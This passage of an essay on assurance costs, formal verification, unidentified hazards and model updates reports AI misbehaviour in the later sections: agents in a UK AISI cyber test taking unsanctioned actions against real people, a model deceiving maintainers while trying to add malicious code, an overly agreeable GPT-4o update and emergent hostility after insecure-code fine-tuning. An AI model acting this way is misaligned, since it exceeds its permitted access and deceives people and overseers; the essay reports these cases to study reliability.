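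Estimates of what each DO-178C level costs come mainly from consultants and tool suppliers, who sell the work they are pricing and rarely publish the project data behind their estimates. The higher price of nuclear-grade equipment is poor evidence that it fails less often, because the buyer is paying for the tests and quality records behind a part that may be physically the same as the commercial version.

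The lack of data is a general problem in software. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) complains that software engineers have no consistent, comparable descriptions of their assurance techniques. She wants a "field guide" that would list, for each technique, what it costs, what skill it needs, which properties it covers and how much confidence it gives. Without one, a developer with a million dollars to spend can't make a principled choice between more testing and more review.

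### The cheapest failure rate

Even without good data, a simple model can show roughly where a developer should stop. Suppose each judged test costs c dollars, and supporting a limit of p takes k/p tests, where k is 3 for 95% confidence. Customers use the system N times a year, and each failure costs L dollars. If the system fails exactly as often as the limit allows, the cost of testing it once and running it for a year is

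ck/p + NLp

The first term is the test bill, which rises as p falls. The second is the expected loss, which falls with p. The total is lowest where a small change in p alters the two terms by equal and opposite amounts, which means that ck/p² = NL. Solving for p gives

p = √(ck/(NL))

At this failure rate the test bill and the expected loss are equal.

If each test costs one cent and a wiped database costs $1 million, the total cost of testing and expected losses for the agent that carries out 3.65 billion tasks a year is lowest at a failure rate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ per task. At that rate, the developer spends about $10.5 million on testing and expects to lose the same amount from ten or eleven wiped databases a year. A stricter target of one wiped database a year, or 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per task, would reduce the expected loss to $1 million but raise the cost of testing to $110 million. That target has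 the lowest total cost only if a wiped database costs about $110 million.

Rough estimates of the inputs are often good enough. Setting the target failure rate at twice or half the rate that minimizes total cost raises that cost by only 25%. A target ten times too strict or too lax makes the total cost about five times as high.

Because of the square root, a loss 100 times larger justifies a target only ten times stricter. Some software failures are still expensive enough to justify very strict targets. Shaw describes how a faulty configuration file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in July 2024 and did an estimated $5 billion or more in damage. If each of the agent's failures cost $5 billion, the cheapest failure rate would be 4 × 10⁻¹¹ per task, and testing would cost about $740 million.

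In the model, a developer that minimised its costs would let more databases be wiped as it gained customers. If the agent's traffic rises a hundredfold, the cheapest failure rate per task falls only tenfold, so failures rise tenfold, from about ten a year to about 100.

This result depends on the shape of the cost curve. Suppose the main expense is making the agent more reliable, and each nine costs a fixed amount a, as in Karpathy's rule. The total cost is then a log₁₀(1/p) + NLp, which is lowest at

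p = a/(NL ln 10)

If each tenfold reduction in the failure rate costs $10 million, the combined cost of assurance and failures is lowest at 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ failures per task, or about four wiped databases a year. In this case, the optimal rate is inversely proportional to traffic, so the developer would aim for about four a year whatever the size of the service.

### Where the model breaks down

Testing measures a failure rate but does not lower it. If the agent wipes a company's records on one task in a million, it will do so about 3,650 times a year no matter how many tests are run. Testing helps when the developer acts on the results, such as by adding a guard or cancelling the release. The first formula also leaves out the work of making the agent reliable enough to pass a failure-free test, which requires a failure rate well below the target. But an agent that reliable would cause much smaller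 losses than the formula assumes.

The developer and its customers may also disagree about L. If a wiped database costs a customer $100 million and the contract limits the developer's liability to $1 million, the developer's cheapest failure rate is ten times the rate that minimises total cost.

Some harms have no acceptable or even meaningful price. Few people would agree that a company may cause an accident that kills 100 people whenever preventing it costs more than some fixed sum. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) combines a calculation with fixed limits. An organisation deciding how much freedom to give a coding agent uses a formula to weigh the expected value of the work against its cost, the expected loss from failures and the human attention it needs. But it may choose only among plans that satisfy its mandatory security and policy rules. An AI developer could likewise set a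 maximum rate for mass-casualty accidents and use the cheapest-rate formula only for harms that money can repair.

The gross-disproportion test requires British nuclear operators to reduce even ordinary risks beyond the point where total cost is lowest. If a regulator applied the test to the agent and required further reductions until their cost reached ten times their benefit, the failure rate would have to fall by a factor of √10, to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

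### What an audit costs

Outsiders have to trust that a developer ran its tests properly and reported them honestly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors check such claims, using confidential information from the company. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Length | What the auditors do | Estimated cost | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
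|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Test one system from outside and largely trust the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff and check that the audited model is the one in use | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Monitor the company continuously and examine any model, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
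| AAL-4 | Continuous | Look for deliberate deception, with unannounced inspections and tests of the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels depend on companies and funders starting to invest heavily soon. Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates with very high uncertainty. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they know the work but may benefit from demand for it. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper, though auditors might spend the savings on more computing power as the stakes rise.

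Unlike DO-178C's levels, an AAL describes how sure the auditor is of a conclusion. An AAL-3 audit could, in principle, establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. None of the AALs corresponds to a failure rate. For example, a typical AAL-1 conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

Spending money to raise confidence in the safety argument can still be better than spending it on more tests. With 99% confidence in that argument, the agent's developer could guarantee only that the agent would wipe no more than about 36 databases a year. A $1 million audit that halved the remaining doubt would lower that limit by about 18 databases, which are worth $18 million at $1 million each. But nobody has measured how much doubt an audit removes, and an auditor who takes the company's word for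 most things may remove very little.

In September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and appoint outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what the standards require.

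By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, auditing each of the six companies once would cost a total of $1.8 million to $3.6 million at AAL-1 and at least $6 million at AAL-2. Both totals are small compared with the $110 million it would cost to test a single agent for a single kind of failure.

### Proofs that used to take decades of work

Unlike testing, a mathematical proof does not take more effort when the target failure rate is lower. The effort depends on the size of the program and the property to be proved, and a proof that a program never crashes covers every use of it. The program could still crash if the proof describes the program or its surroundings incorrectly.

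For most software, formal verification has taken too much initial work to be practical. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs may do). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about half a day per line of code, assuming 220 working days in a year. Other projects have needed less proof per line. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a verified program that translates C code into machine code, are eight times as long as CompCert itself.

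The work of verifying seL4 has also kept growing, because a change of hardware can require years of further proof. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains seL4's proofs, reported in August that it had finished proving that seL4 keeps secrets from leaking between applications on AArch64, a widely used type of processor. It had proved in 2024 that the kernel works as specified on those processors, and in 2025 that applications can't tamper with each other.

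AI has made this work much faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The researchers started with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. They automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). The proofs run to about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as seL4's. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

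A fuzz test might try billions of inputs, but the proof covers every possible 64-megabyte file, which is more than anyone could ever test.

But Claude proved less about each program than the seL4 team did. The seL4 proofs show that the kernel meets its specification, while Claude's show that a program exits normally, without a crash or memory error. A library that passes could still return wrong answers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test entry points in a modelled computing environment. Other ways of calling the same libraries may still fail.

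*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious project on the correctness of a security protocol. AI agents at Google DeepMind verified the main software library of Signal, the encrypted messaging service. They proved, for example, that someone who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor.

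Nobody has to read the 6.5 million lines of proof, because a small, well-checked program examines every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs are one of the best uses for language models because their mistakes do little harm. If a proof is invalid, the program rejects it and the model tries again. But people do have to trust the other 26,000 lines, which are three times the length of seL4's code.

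Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to these descriptions. Shaw gives an example from Leveson of what can go wrong. A chemical reactor's control software was required to leave all "controlled variables" as they were if a fault occurred. The engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought the phrase referred to settings such as the position of a valve. A fault occurred just after the software had opened the valve that let in more catalyst, so the software left it open and the reactor overheated. A proof that the program followed the programmers' specification would still have succeeded.

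Mathematics has less of this difficulty, which may partly explain AI's fast progress there. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude took 11 days to produce a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, containing 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate results. The theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means.

Published figures for the speed-up vary in quality. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports that its method was 350 times faster than verification by hand, but this is the company's own figure, and it is for translating material from one proof language to another. The same factor would reduce seL4's 20 person-years to about three person-weeks, though verifying an operating system from scratch is harder than translation.

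For AI systems, making proofs easier to produce helps most with the conventional software around the model. Nobody can write a precise specification of what a general-purpose model should do, so the whole model can't be proved correct. But a permission system's rule, such as "no task may delete a backup", can be stated exactly. The agent's developer needed the chance of a fault in that system to be below about one in 3,700. If a proof that once took several specialists a year now takes an AI a few days, the developer can spend most of its effort checking that the specification covers every way of deleting the records.

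### Cheaper tests

Testing is also getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price at which any AI model could reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

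If a judged test cost 13 times less, the cost of supporting the agent's target of one wiped database a year would drop from $110 million to about $8.4 million. The cheapest failure rate would fall from 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ to 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per task. After just under two years at this pace, the target would be the cheapest choice even if each wiped database cost only $1 million.

That forecast is probably too optimistic. The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls by only 4.7-fold a year. The trend also varies between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another.

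A more basic problem is that Roodman and Bye measured the price of a fixed level of performance, but a developer about to release its best model has to test that model, which may be no cheaper than its predecessor. The savings apply more clearly to the judge. If checking whether a database still exists takes no more skill this year than last, the developer can use a cheaper model for it.

The cost of human work doesn't fall with the price of AI either. Suppose half of the one-cent cost of a test pays people to investigate alarms and check the judge. A 13-fold fall in the price of AI then reduces the total cost by only 46%, and cheaper AI can't reduce it by more than half unless the developer also reduces the human work.

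Software companies have already met this limit. Bhati describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site for sharing code. Autonomous coding agents raised the number of code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Bhati argues that this is because review, testing and integration have not sped up as much as writing code. He proposes tracking a "verification tax", the cost of automated checks, review, security analysis and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. If generation becomes 13 times cheaper and checking costs stay the same, this ratio rises 13-fold. Bhati warns against simply trying to lower the ratio, since a company could do that by skipping tests, and recommends reducing the cost of verification for a fixed reliability target.

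## Hazards that no one has identified

Engineers can set a target failure rate, an assurance level and tests only for a hazard they have listed. A hazard missing from the list gets none of these, however strict the other targets are, and a hazard whose severity they underestimate gets too little work. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that industry safety standards focus on specifically identified hazards and assume that a person supervises the vehicle. Setting targets for identified hazards failed on the Boeing 737 MAX even with two pilots on board.

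### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added MCAS, software that moves the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS read this angle from a single sensor. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, that sensor read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed in March 2019 after a similar sensor error. The two crashes killed 346 people.

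Boeing had listed the hazard of MCAS activating when it should not. The US National Transportation Safety Board reports in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019) that Boeing classified this hazard as "major" in normal flight, meaning that it might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. The FAA's limit for a major failure is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, 10,000 times its limit for a catastrophic one.

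The classification also determined how much analysis Boeing had to do. According to KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, two methods were mandatory only for hazardous or catastrophic failures. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from each way a part can fail and works out the consequences. Fault tree analysis starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. KNKT found that the first method could have revealed the danger of relying on one sensor. Aviation's rule that no single failure may lead to a catastrophe didn't help either, because it applies only to failures that someone has recognised as catastrophic.

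Following FAA guidance, Boeing based its classification on the assumption that a crew would respond correctly within three seconds and could hold the nose up with the control column alone. It tested this in a simulator by moving the tail directly, without simulating the faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore did not get the stall warning or the airspeed and altitude alerts that a faulty sensor set off on the accident flights. KNKT also found that the tail never reached the limit of MCAS's authority in these tests, although Boeing told the NTSB that it had.

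People at Boeing had noticed many of the individual problems. The US House Transportation Committee gives these examples in its *Final Committee Report*:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing noted this in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that it told the FAA.
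- In 2016, an employee responsible for representing the FAA's interests asked about repeated activation. Boeing judged it no worse than a single activation.
- Boeing identified false sensor data as a possible failure but did not analyse it, citing engineering judgment.
- Boeing did not use the simulator to test the loss of one sensor followed by false data from the other, because it considered the combination extremely improbable.

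In the last case, a low probability became a reason not to test a failure's effects. But engineers have to know those effects before they can decide how rare the failure needs to be.

The international regulators who reviewed the 737 MAX's certification found that the documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*). The hazard list left out the whole sequence from a bad sensor, through repeated activation, to an overloaded crew.

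After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft could suffer more than 15 fatal crashes in 30 years, assuming that one crew in 100 would fail to react properly. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, that would be about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour, or 35 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The House Transportation Committee thinks even this estimate was too optimistic, given the test pilot's result. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came three months after the estimate.

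According to the FAA (2022), an independent panel required Boeing to submit fault trees for MCAS and accepted a new integrated assessment before the 737 MAX returned to service. The FAA also looked for hazards in the proposed remedies. It rejected a proposal to let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, partly because a pilot who pulled the wrong breaker could silence the warning and create a new hazard without noticing.

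### Covering what is not on the list

Nuclear engineers use design-basis events, severe events that a plant must withstand, to represent many milder ones. A standard example is a complete break of the largest cooling pipe. If the emergency system can replace the water lost through that break, it should also cope with smaller leaks that nobody has described.

A milder event can be harder to handle. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open and caused a small leak. The operators believed the reactor had too much water because of misleading instrument readings, so they cut back the emergency cooling. The presidential commission on the accident criticised the industry for concentrating on large breaks. An event can also exceed the design basis. The tsunami that hit Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 was more than twice as high as the plant's designers had allowed for.

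The car industry's ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera can't make out a pedestrian against low sun. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by improving the design, and search for unknown ones with varied simulations and long road tests. Before release, they must argue that the remaining risk from both groups is acceptable, which requires some estimate of the risk from scenarios nobody has identified.

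### Counting what has appeared once

Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, provides such an estimate. Suppose a particular kind of failure occurs in any one run with probability p. The chance of seeing it exactly once in N runs is Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. The chance of not seeing it in N runs and then seeing it in the next is p(1 − p)ᴺ. When p is small, the first expression is almost exactly N times the second. Adding up over all kinds of failure gives

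chance that the next run shows a new kind ≈ n₁/N

where n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

If a developer runs an AI agent 100,000 times and sees 40 kinds of failure once each, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is about 40/100,000, or 4 × 10⁻⁴. At 10 million tasks a day, the agent would produce about 4,000 failures of kinds the tests had missed on its first day of use.

The estimate does not measure how severe the new failures will be, and it assumes that the tests match real use. It also depends on how the developer sorts failures into kinds. If the developer grouped the 40 failures into 20 kinds with two examples each, n₁ and the estimate would both be zero, even though the agent had not changed. Even with sensible categories, an estimate of zero is weak evidence about very rare failures. A kind of failure that occurs on average once in 100,000 runs has a 37% chance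 of not appearing in a test of 100,000 runs.

### When rare kinds are very numerous

Finding a new kind of failure helps most if fixing it removes a good part of the risk. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) uses two imaginary self-driving cars to show why a fix may not do so. Each car meets a dangerous surprise once in a million miles and drives a billion miles in testing. The row for kinds seen once follows from Koopman's figures.

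| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Share of kinds seen in the test | Nearly all | 1% |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost none | About 990 |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | Very many | 1.01 million |

Engineers working on the second car would fix about 1,000 problems and improve its safety by 1%. To halve its rate of surprises, they would have to test it for about 69 billion miles, about 255 times the distance Waymo had driven by mid-2026, and fix every problem they found.

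Good–Turing estimation can distinguish the two cars before anyone makes the repairs. For the second car, 990 kinds of failure each seen once in a billion miles imply a new kind every 1.01 million miles, which matches Koopman's figure. A developer who keeps finding mostly new kinds of failure therefore has reason to doubt that more testing and fixing will be enough.

Koopman's example does not establish how many kinds of surprise real roads contain, and his slides put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", a pattern in which very rare events add up to a large share of the total. His later *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* is more definite, arguing that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and learned that there are too many unusual cases to catch them all. Many are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign is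 a pedestrian, but a person holding a stop sign on a loose pole may be a construction worker who wants the car to stay where it is. Retraining may also fail to fix a known problem. Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

### A system with no fixed use

A car has a known purpose, but customers may use a general-purpose model to write poems, manage payrolls or run laboratory equipment, so its developer can't list the hazards of each use. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. A customer who installs the model for one task can make a better list of hazards, but may know little about how the model fails.

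A test in July 2026 showed how an evaluator can overlook a hazard. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well AI agents solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and deceived people in the attempt. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

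AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Boeing made a similar mistake when it gave MCAS more authority without updating its failure analysis.

The behaviour was not rare. Nine of the ten runs in which it occurred were among the 43 in which AISI tested Mythos 5. A few dozen runs would probably have been enough to reveal the problem to someone looking for it, although the runs were not independent, because some agents reused what others had left behind. AISI cautions that it cannot say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

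Once people know about a hazard, they can search for it. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which a misconfiguration had connected its models to the internet during tests that were supposed to be offline. It had Claude review 9.2 million test transcripts that showed signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

### When someone is looking for the failure

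A model has no single failure rate, because the rate depends on the mix of inputs, and an attacker chooses inputs that cause failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a billion. With 10 million ordinary prompts a day, it would fail about once every 100 days. If an attacker finds such a prompt and publishes it, and 1,000 people use it every day, the same model will fail 1,000 times a day.

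A limit on the share of attacks that succeed has a similar weakness. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also learn from their failures and share what works, so their chance of success may rise above 1%.

A developer can instead state how much effort an attack would take, for example that skilled testers with full access found no way past the safeguards in 1,000 hours. Nuclear regulators similarly use a design-basis threat, which describes the attackers a site must be able to resist. Such a claim concerns the attacker's resources and can't be converted into a yearly frequency. This is partly why safety and security have historically had separate assurance cases. Feakins and colleagues think some work on frontier AI has overlooked this separation.

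### Estimate the risk or limit the damage

Some researchers want to quantify these risks anyway. Probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s, starts with an event such as a pipe break and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails. Analysts multiply the probabilities along each path, then add the results for the paths that end in harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) describes a version for AI. Assessors look for hazards by working through a model's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools. They trace how each hazard could harm society and give ranges for its likelihood and severity, along with their assumptions. Kodiak, a self-driving truck company, says its safety case uses probabilistic risk assessment and a tool that searches for unusual situations.

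Even a very wide range can be informative. The agent in the example above had a 4 × 10⁻⁴ chance per task of a new kind of failure. If between one in a million and one in a thousand of those failures were severe, the agent would cause between 1.5 and 1,500 severe failures a year over 3.65 billion tasks. Even the low end of that range exceeds a target of one a year. The FAA's estimate for the 737 MAX was similarly crude but still gave a clear warning.

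The main objection is that the calculation adds up only the paths someone has thought of. A wide range around each of them doesn't cover a missing path. Any allowance for missing paths is largely a guess, and so is any estimate of the chance that the whole analysis is flawed. A precise-looking total can also discourage people from searching further, as happened with Boeing's "extremely improbable" combination of sensor failures.

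The alternative is to stop relying on numbers and limit what the system can do, whatever causes a failure. A developer can deny an agent access to certain systems, confine it to an isolated network, and keep backups that it can't reach. Like the guards discussed earlier, these measures can work against hazards that nobody has identified. AISI chose this approach after its incident and is adding tighter network controls and real-time monitoring. It says that containment should not depend on a model complying with its limits.

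Containment makes an agent less useful by limiting its access. AISI had allowed internet access to measure what the models could really do. Recovery also has limits. Robotaxi companies rely on remote staff to help when a car can't handle a situation, but Koopman points out that the car must first detect that it needs help, and machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The remote assistant then needs enough time, information and control to resolve the problem. Some harms, such as the release of instructions for a weapon, can't be reversed.

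Hard limits make most sense where a single failure would be irreversible, because a developer would discover too late that an estimate was wrong by a factor of 1,000. For harms that people can repair, even rough estimates help a developer decide which to work on first.

### What aviation's record rests on

The sociologist John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that airliners owe their safety more to service experience than to calculation. Tests and models can't establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, he argues, because they depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly similar aircraft for a great many hours, and investigators study each accident. Over time, this exposes mistaken assumptions and hazards that nobody had identified.

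The 737 MAX fits this account fairly well. Its aircraft family had been flying since the 1960s, and the fatal flaw was in a new function. But it also shows how a company can make a change look smaller than it is. According to the House Transportation Committee, Boeing decided in 2013 to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a "new function" might lead to more certification work and pilot training.

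Koopman gives more credit to standards, independent checks and a proactive search for hazards. He accepts that early aviation learned by fixing problems as they appeared, but argues that the industry could not have reached its present safety by waiting for crashes. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the industry has followed strict procedures and changed its designs slowly over the same decades.

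If Downer is even partly right, an AI developer that adopted aviation's calculations would get only part of the benefit. It would also need long experience with similar systems, and it would have to survive the accidents it learned from. Downer doubts that the nuclear industry can learn this way, because there are too few reactors and a single accident can do too much harm.

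## Systems that change faster than they can be tested

A test measures the failure rate of one version of a system, and AI developers often replace a version within months. If a developer can run and judge r tests a day and releases a new version every T days, each version gets at most rT tests. By the 3/p rule, the lowest failure rate they can support at 95% confidence is

p = 3/(rT)

Suppose the developer of the agent that carries out 10 million tasks a day also runs 10 million tests a day and replaces the model every 60 days. At six minutes a test, the testing takes about 42,000 copies running day and night. Each version can pass at most 600 million tests before it is replaced, enough to support a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹ failures per task. The target of one wiped database a year requires a limit about 18 times lower.

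Even 5 × 10⁻⁹ is optimistic, because the test would end on the day the version retires. To support the target with six days of testing, leaving 54 days for use, the developer would need about 7.6 million copies. The developer would also have to pay the $110 million test bill for each version, or about $660 million a year.

Moderate targets are much easier to verify each time the system changes. If a permission system guards the agent's access to the records, so that the agent itself needs a limit of only one attempt in a million tasks, 3 million tests are enough, and they take about seven hours. The developer can also keep the same permission system when replacing the model, so the evidence about that system remains valid.

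### Proven in use

Developers could avoid much of this testing if evidence about one version also counted for the next. *Certified Control* (2021), which proposes a safety design for self-driving cars, takes the strict view that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from miles driven before the change.

Industrial standards similarly restrict "proven in use" claims, in which a developer cites a component's past operation as evidence that it is reliable enough for a new application. According to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), IEC 61508 accepts such evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Ladkin and Littlewood add that the records must include even failures that another failure masked. A chatbot's logs would rarely meet this condition, because they usually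 record the model's answers but not whether those answers were right.

Salako and colleagues think the rule about identical systems may be too strict. Small changes can drastically reduce reliability, but they rarely do, so the old record is still relevant. How relevant depends on why the assessor believes the new version is no worse. Their examples include:

- The developer adds an independent safety monitor. The new system then fails only where the old one would have failed too, unless the monitor itself causes trouble.
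- The developer fixes known faults. Fixes sometimes introduce new faults, so the assessor's confidence should depend on how often similar fixes have done so.
- A better team builds a replacement using better methods. Such replacements are usually more reliable, but this one could be an exception.

Removing a permission from an AI agent, like adding a monitor, can only reduce what the agent is able to do. Retraining is closer to replacing the model, because it can change the model's answer to any input.

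### A new version believed to be no worse

Suppose an assessor knows that the old version of a system fails once in 10,000 demands and is 99% confident that the new version is no worse. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) derive a limit on the new version's expected failure probability. It is equivalent to the x + y − xy bound, where x is the probability that the new version is worse and y is the old version's failure probability. Before any tests, the new version's expected failure probability could be as high as about 1%, because in the worst case a version that is worse fails every time.

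A few tests would rule out a version that fails every time, so the doubt matters less once testing begins. Zhao and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much testing an updated self-driving car would need. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. With 90% prior confidence that it is a hundred times safer than human drivers, this is enough for 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than they are. To make the same claim for the new version, the assessor needs more miles without a death:

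| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Miles the new version must drive |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

If an assessor is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version must drive more than twice as far as the old one did. This is because the assessor had a strong reason to trust the old version before it drove at all, but has only this belief about the new one. More miles on the old version barely help, because they can't show whether the update did harm. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, an assessor with 80% confidence always needs at least 160 million new miles. With 99% confidence, about 93 million miles on the old version would make new miles unnecessary.

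The same proportions apply to the agent if its developer starts out 90% confident that the old version is a hundred times better than the target. If the old version has then passed 2.7 billion tests without a failure and the developer is 99% confident in the update, the new version needs about 760 million tests. At 10 million tests a day, that takes 76 days, which is longer than the version will be in use. If the developer is only 80% confident in the update, testing takes almost two years.

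Doubt also accumulates with each update. If each of six updates in a year has a 1% chance of making the agent worse, the assessor can be only about 94% confident that the last version is no worse than the first.

An assessor can't reuse the old version's prior for an update, even if the update is certain to be an improvement. Littlewood and colleagues warn that doing so makes predictions too optimistic once the new version has passed some tests. Suppose the old version had a 10% chance of containing a fault that causes failure on half of all demands, and the update reduces that failure rate to one demand in 1,000. A hundred tests would almost certainly expose the original fault but have only about a 10% chance of exposing the milder one, so passing them is weaker evidence that the new version is free of the fault.

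Evidence also loses value when a system stays the same but its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. Difficult scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves to future work the case where the software is updated at the same time.

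### Whether AI updates are no worse

Even 80% confidence in an AI model needs to be supported by an argument. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the update had made the model excessively agreeable. Most of the company's tests had gone well, but none of its release tests specifically measured this behaviour.

A narrow change can also have broad effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original never did. A developer therefore can't safely retest only the skill it meant to change. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary updates do harm, because the researchers chose the data and the questions.

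New models can also behave worse because they are more capable. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, so experience with earlier models was a poor guide to its behaviour.

Rabanser and colleagues found that newer agents broke fewer rules in simulated customer service. But an update can reduce failures on average and still introduce a new, rare one, and the assessor needs confidence about a particular harm. A track record alone would take a long time to provide that confidence, since 99% confidence that the next update will be harmless requires 98 harmless updates in a row.

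### How regulators approve changes

Aircraft manufacturers can apply to amend an existing certificate instead of seeking a new one. The FAA generally applies its current rules to the areas that a significant change affects, and older rules can still cover the rest. This avoids much repeated work, but it also gives companies a reason to make changes look small. The FAA approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to a certificate from 1967, and Boeing made the aircraft's MCAS flight-control software look like a smaller change than it was.

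*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) reports that the FAA's roadmap separates models trained before deployment from those that keep learning in service. The FAA plans additional oversight for models that keep learning, including monitoring them while they run.

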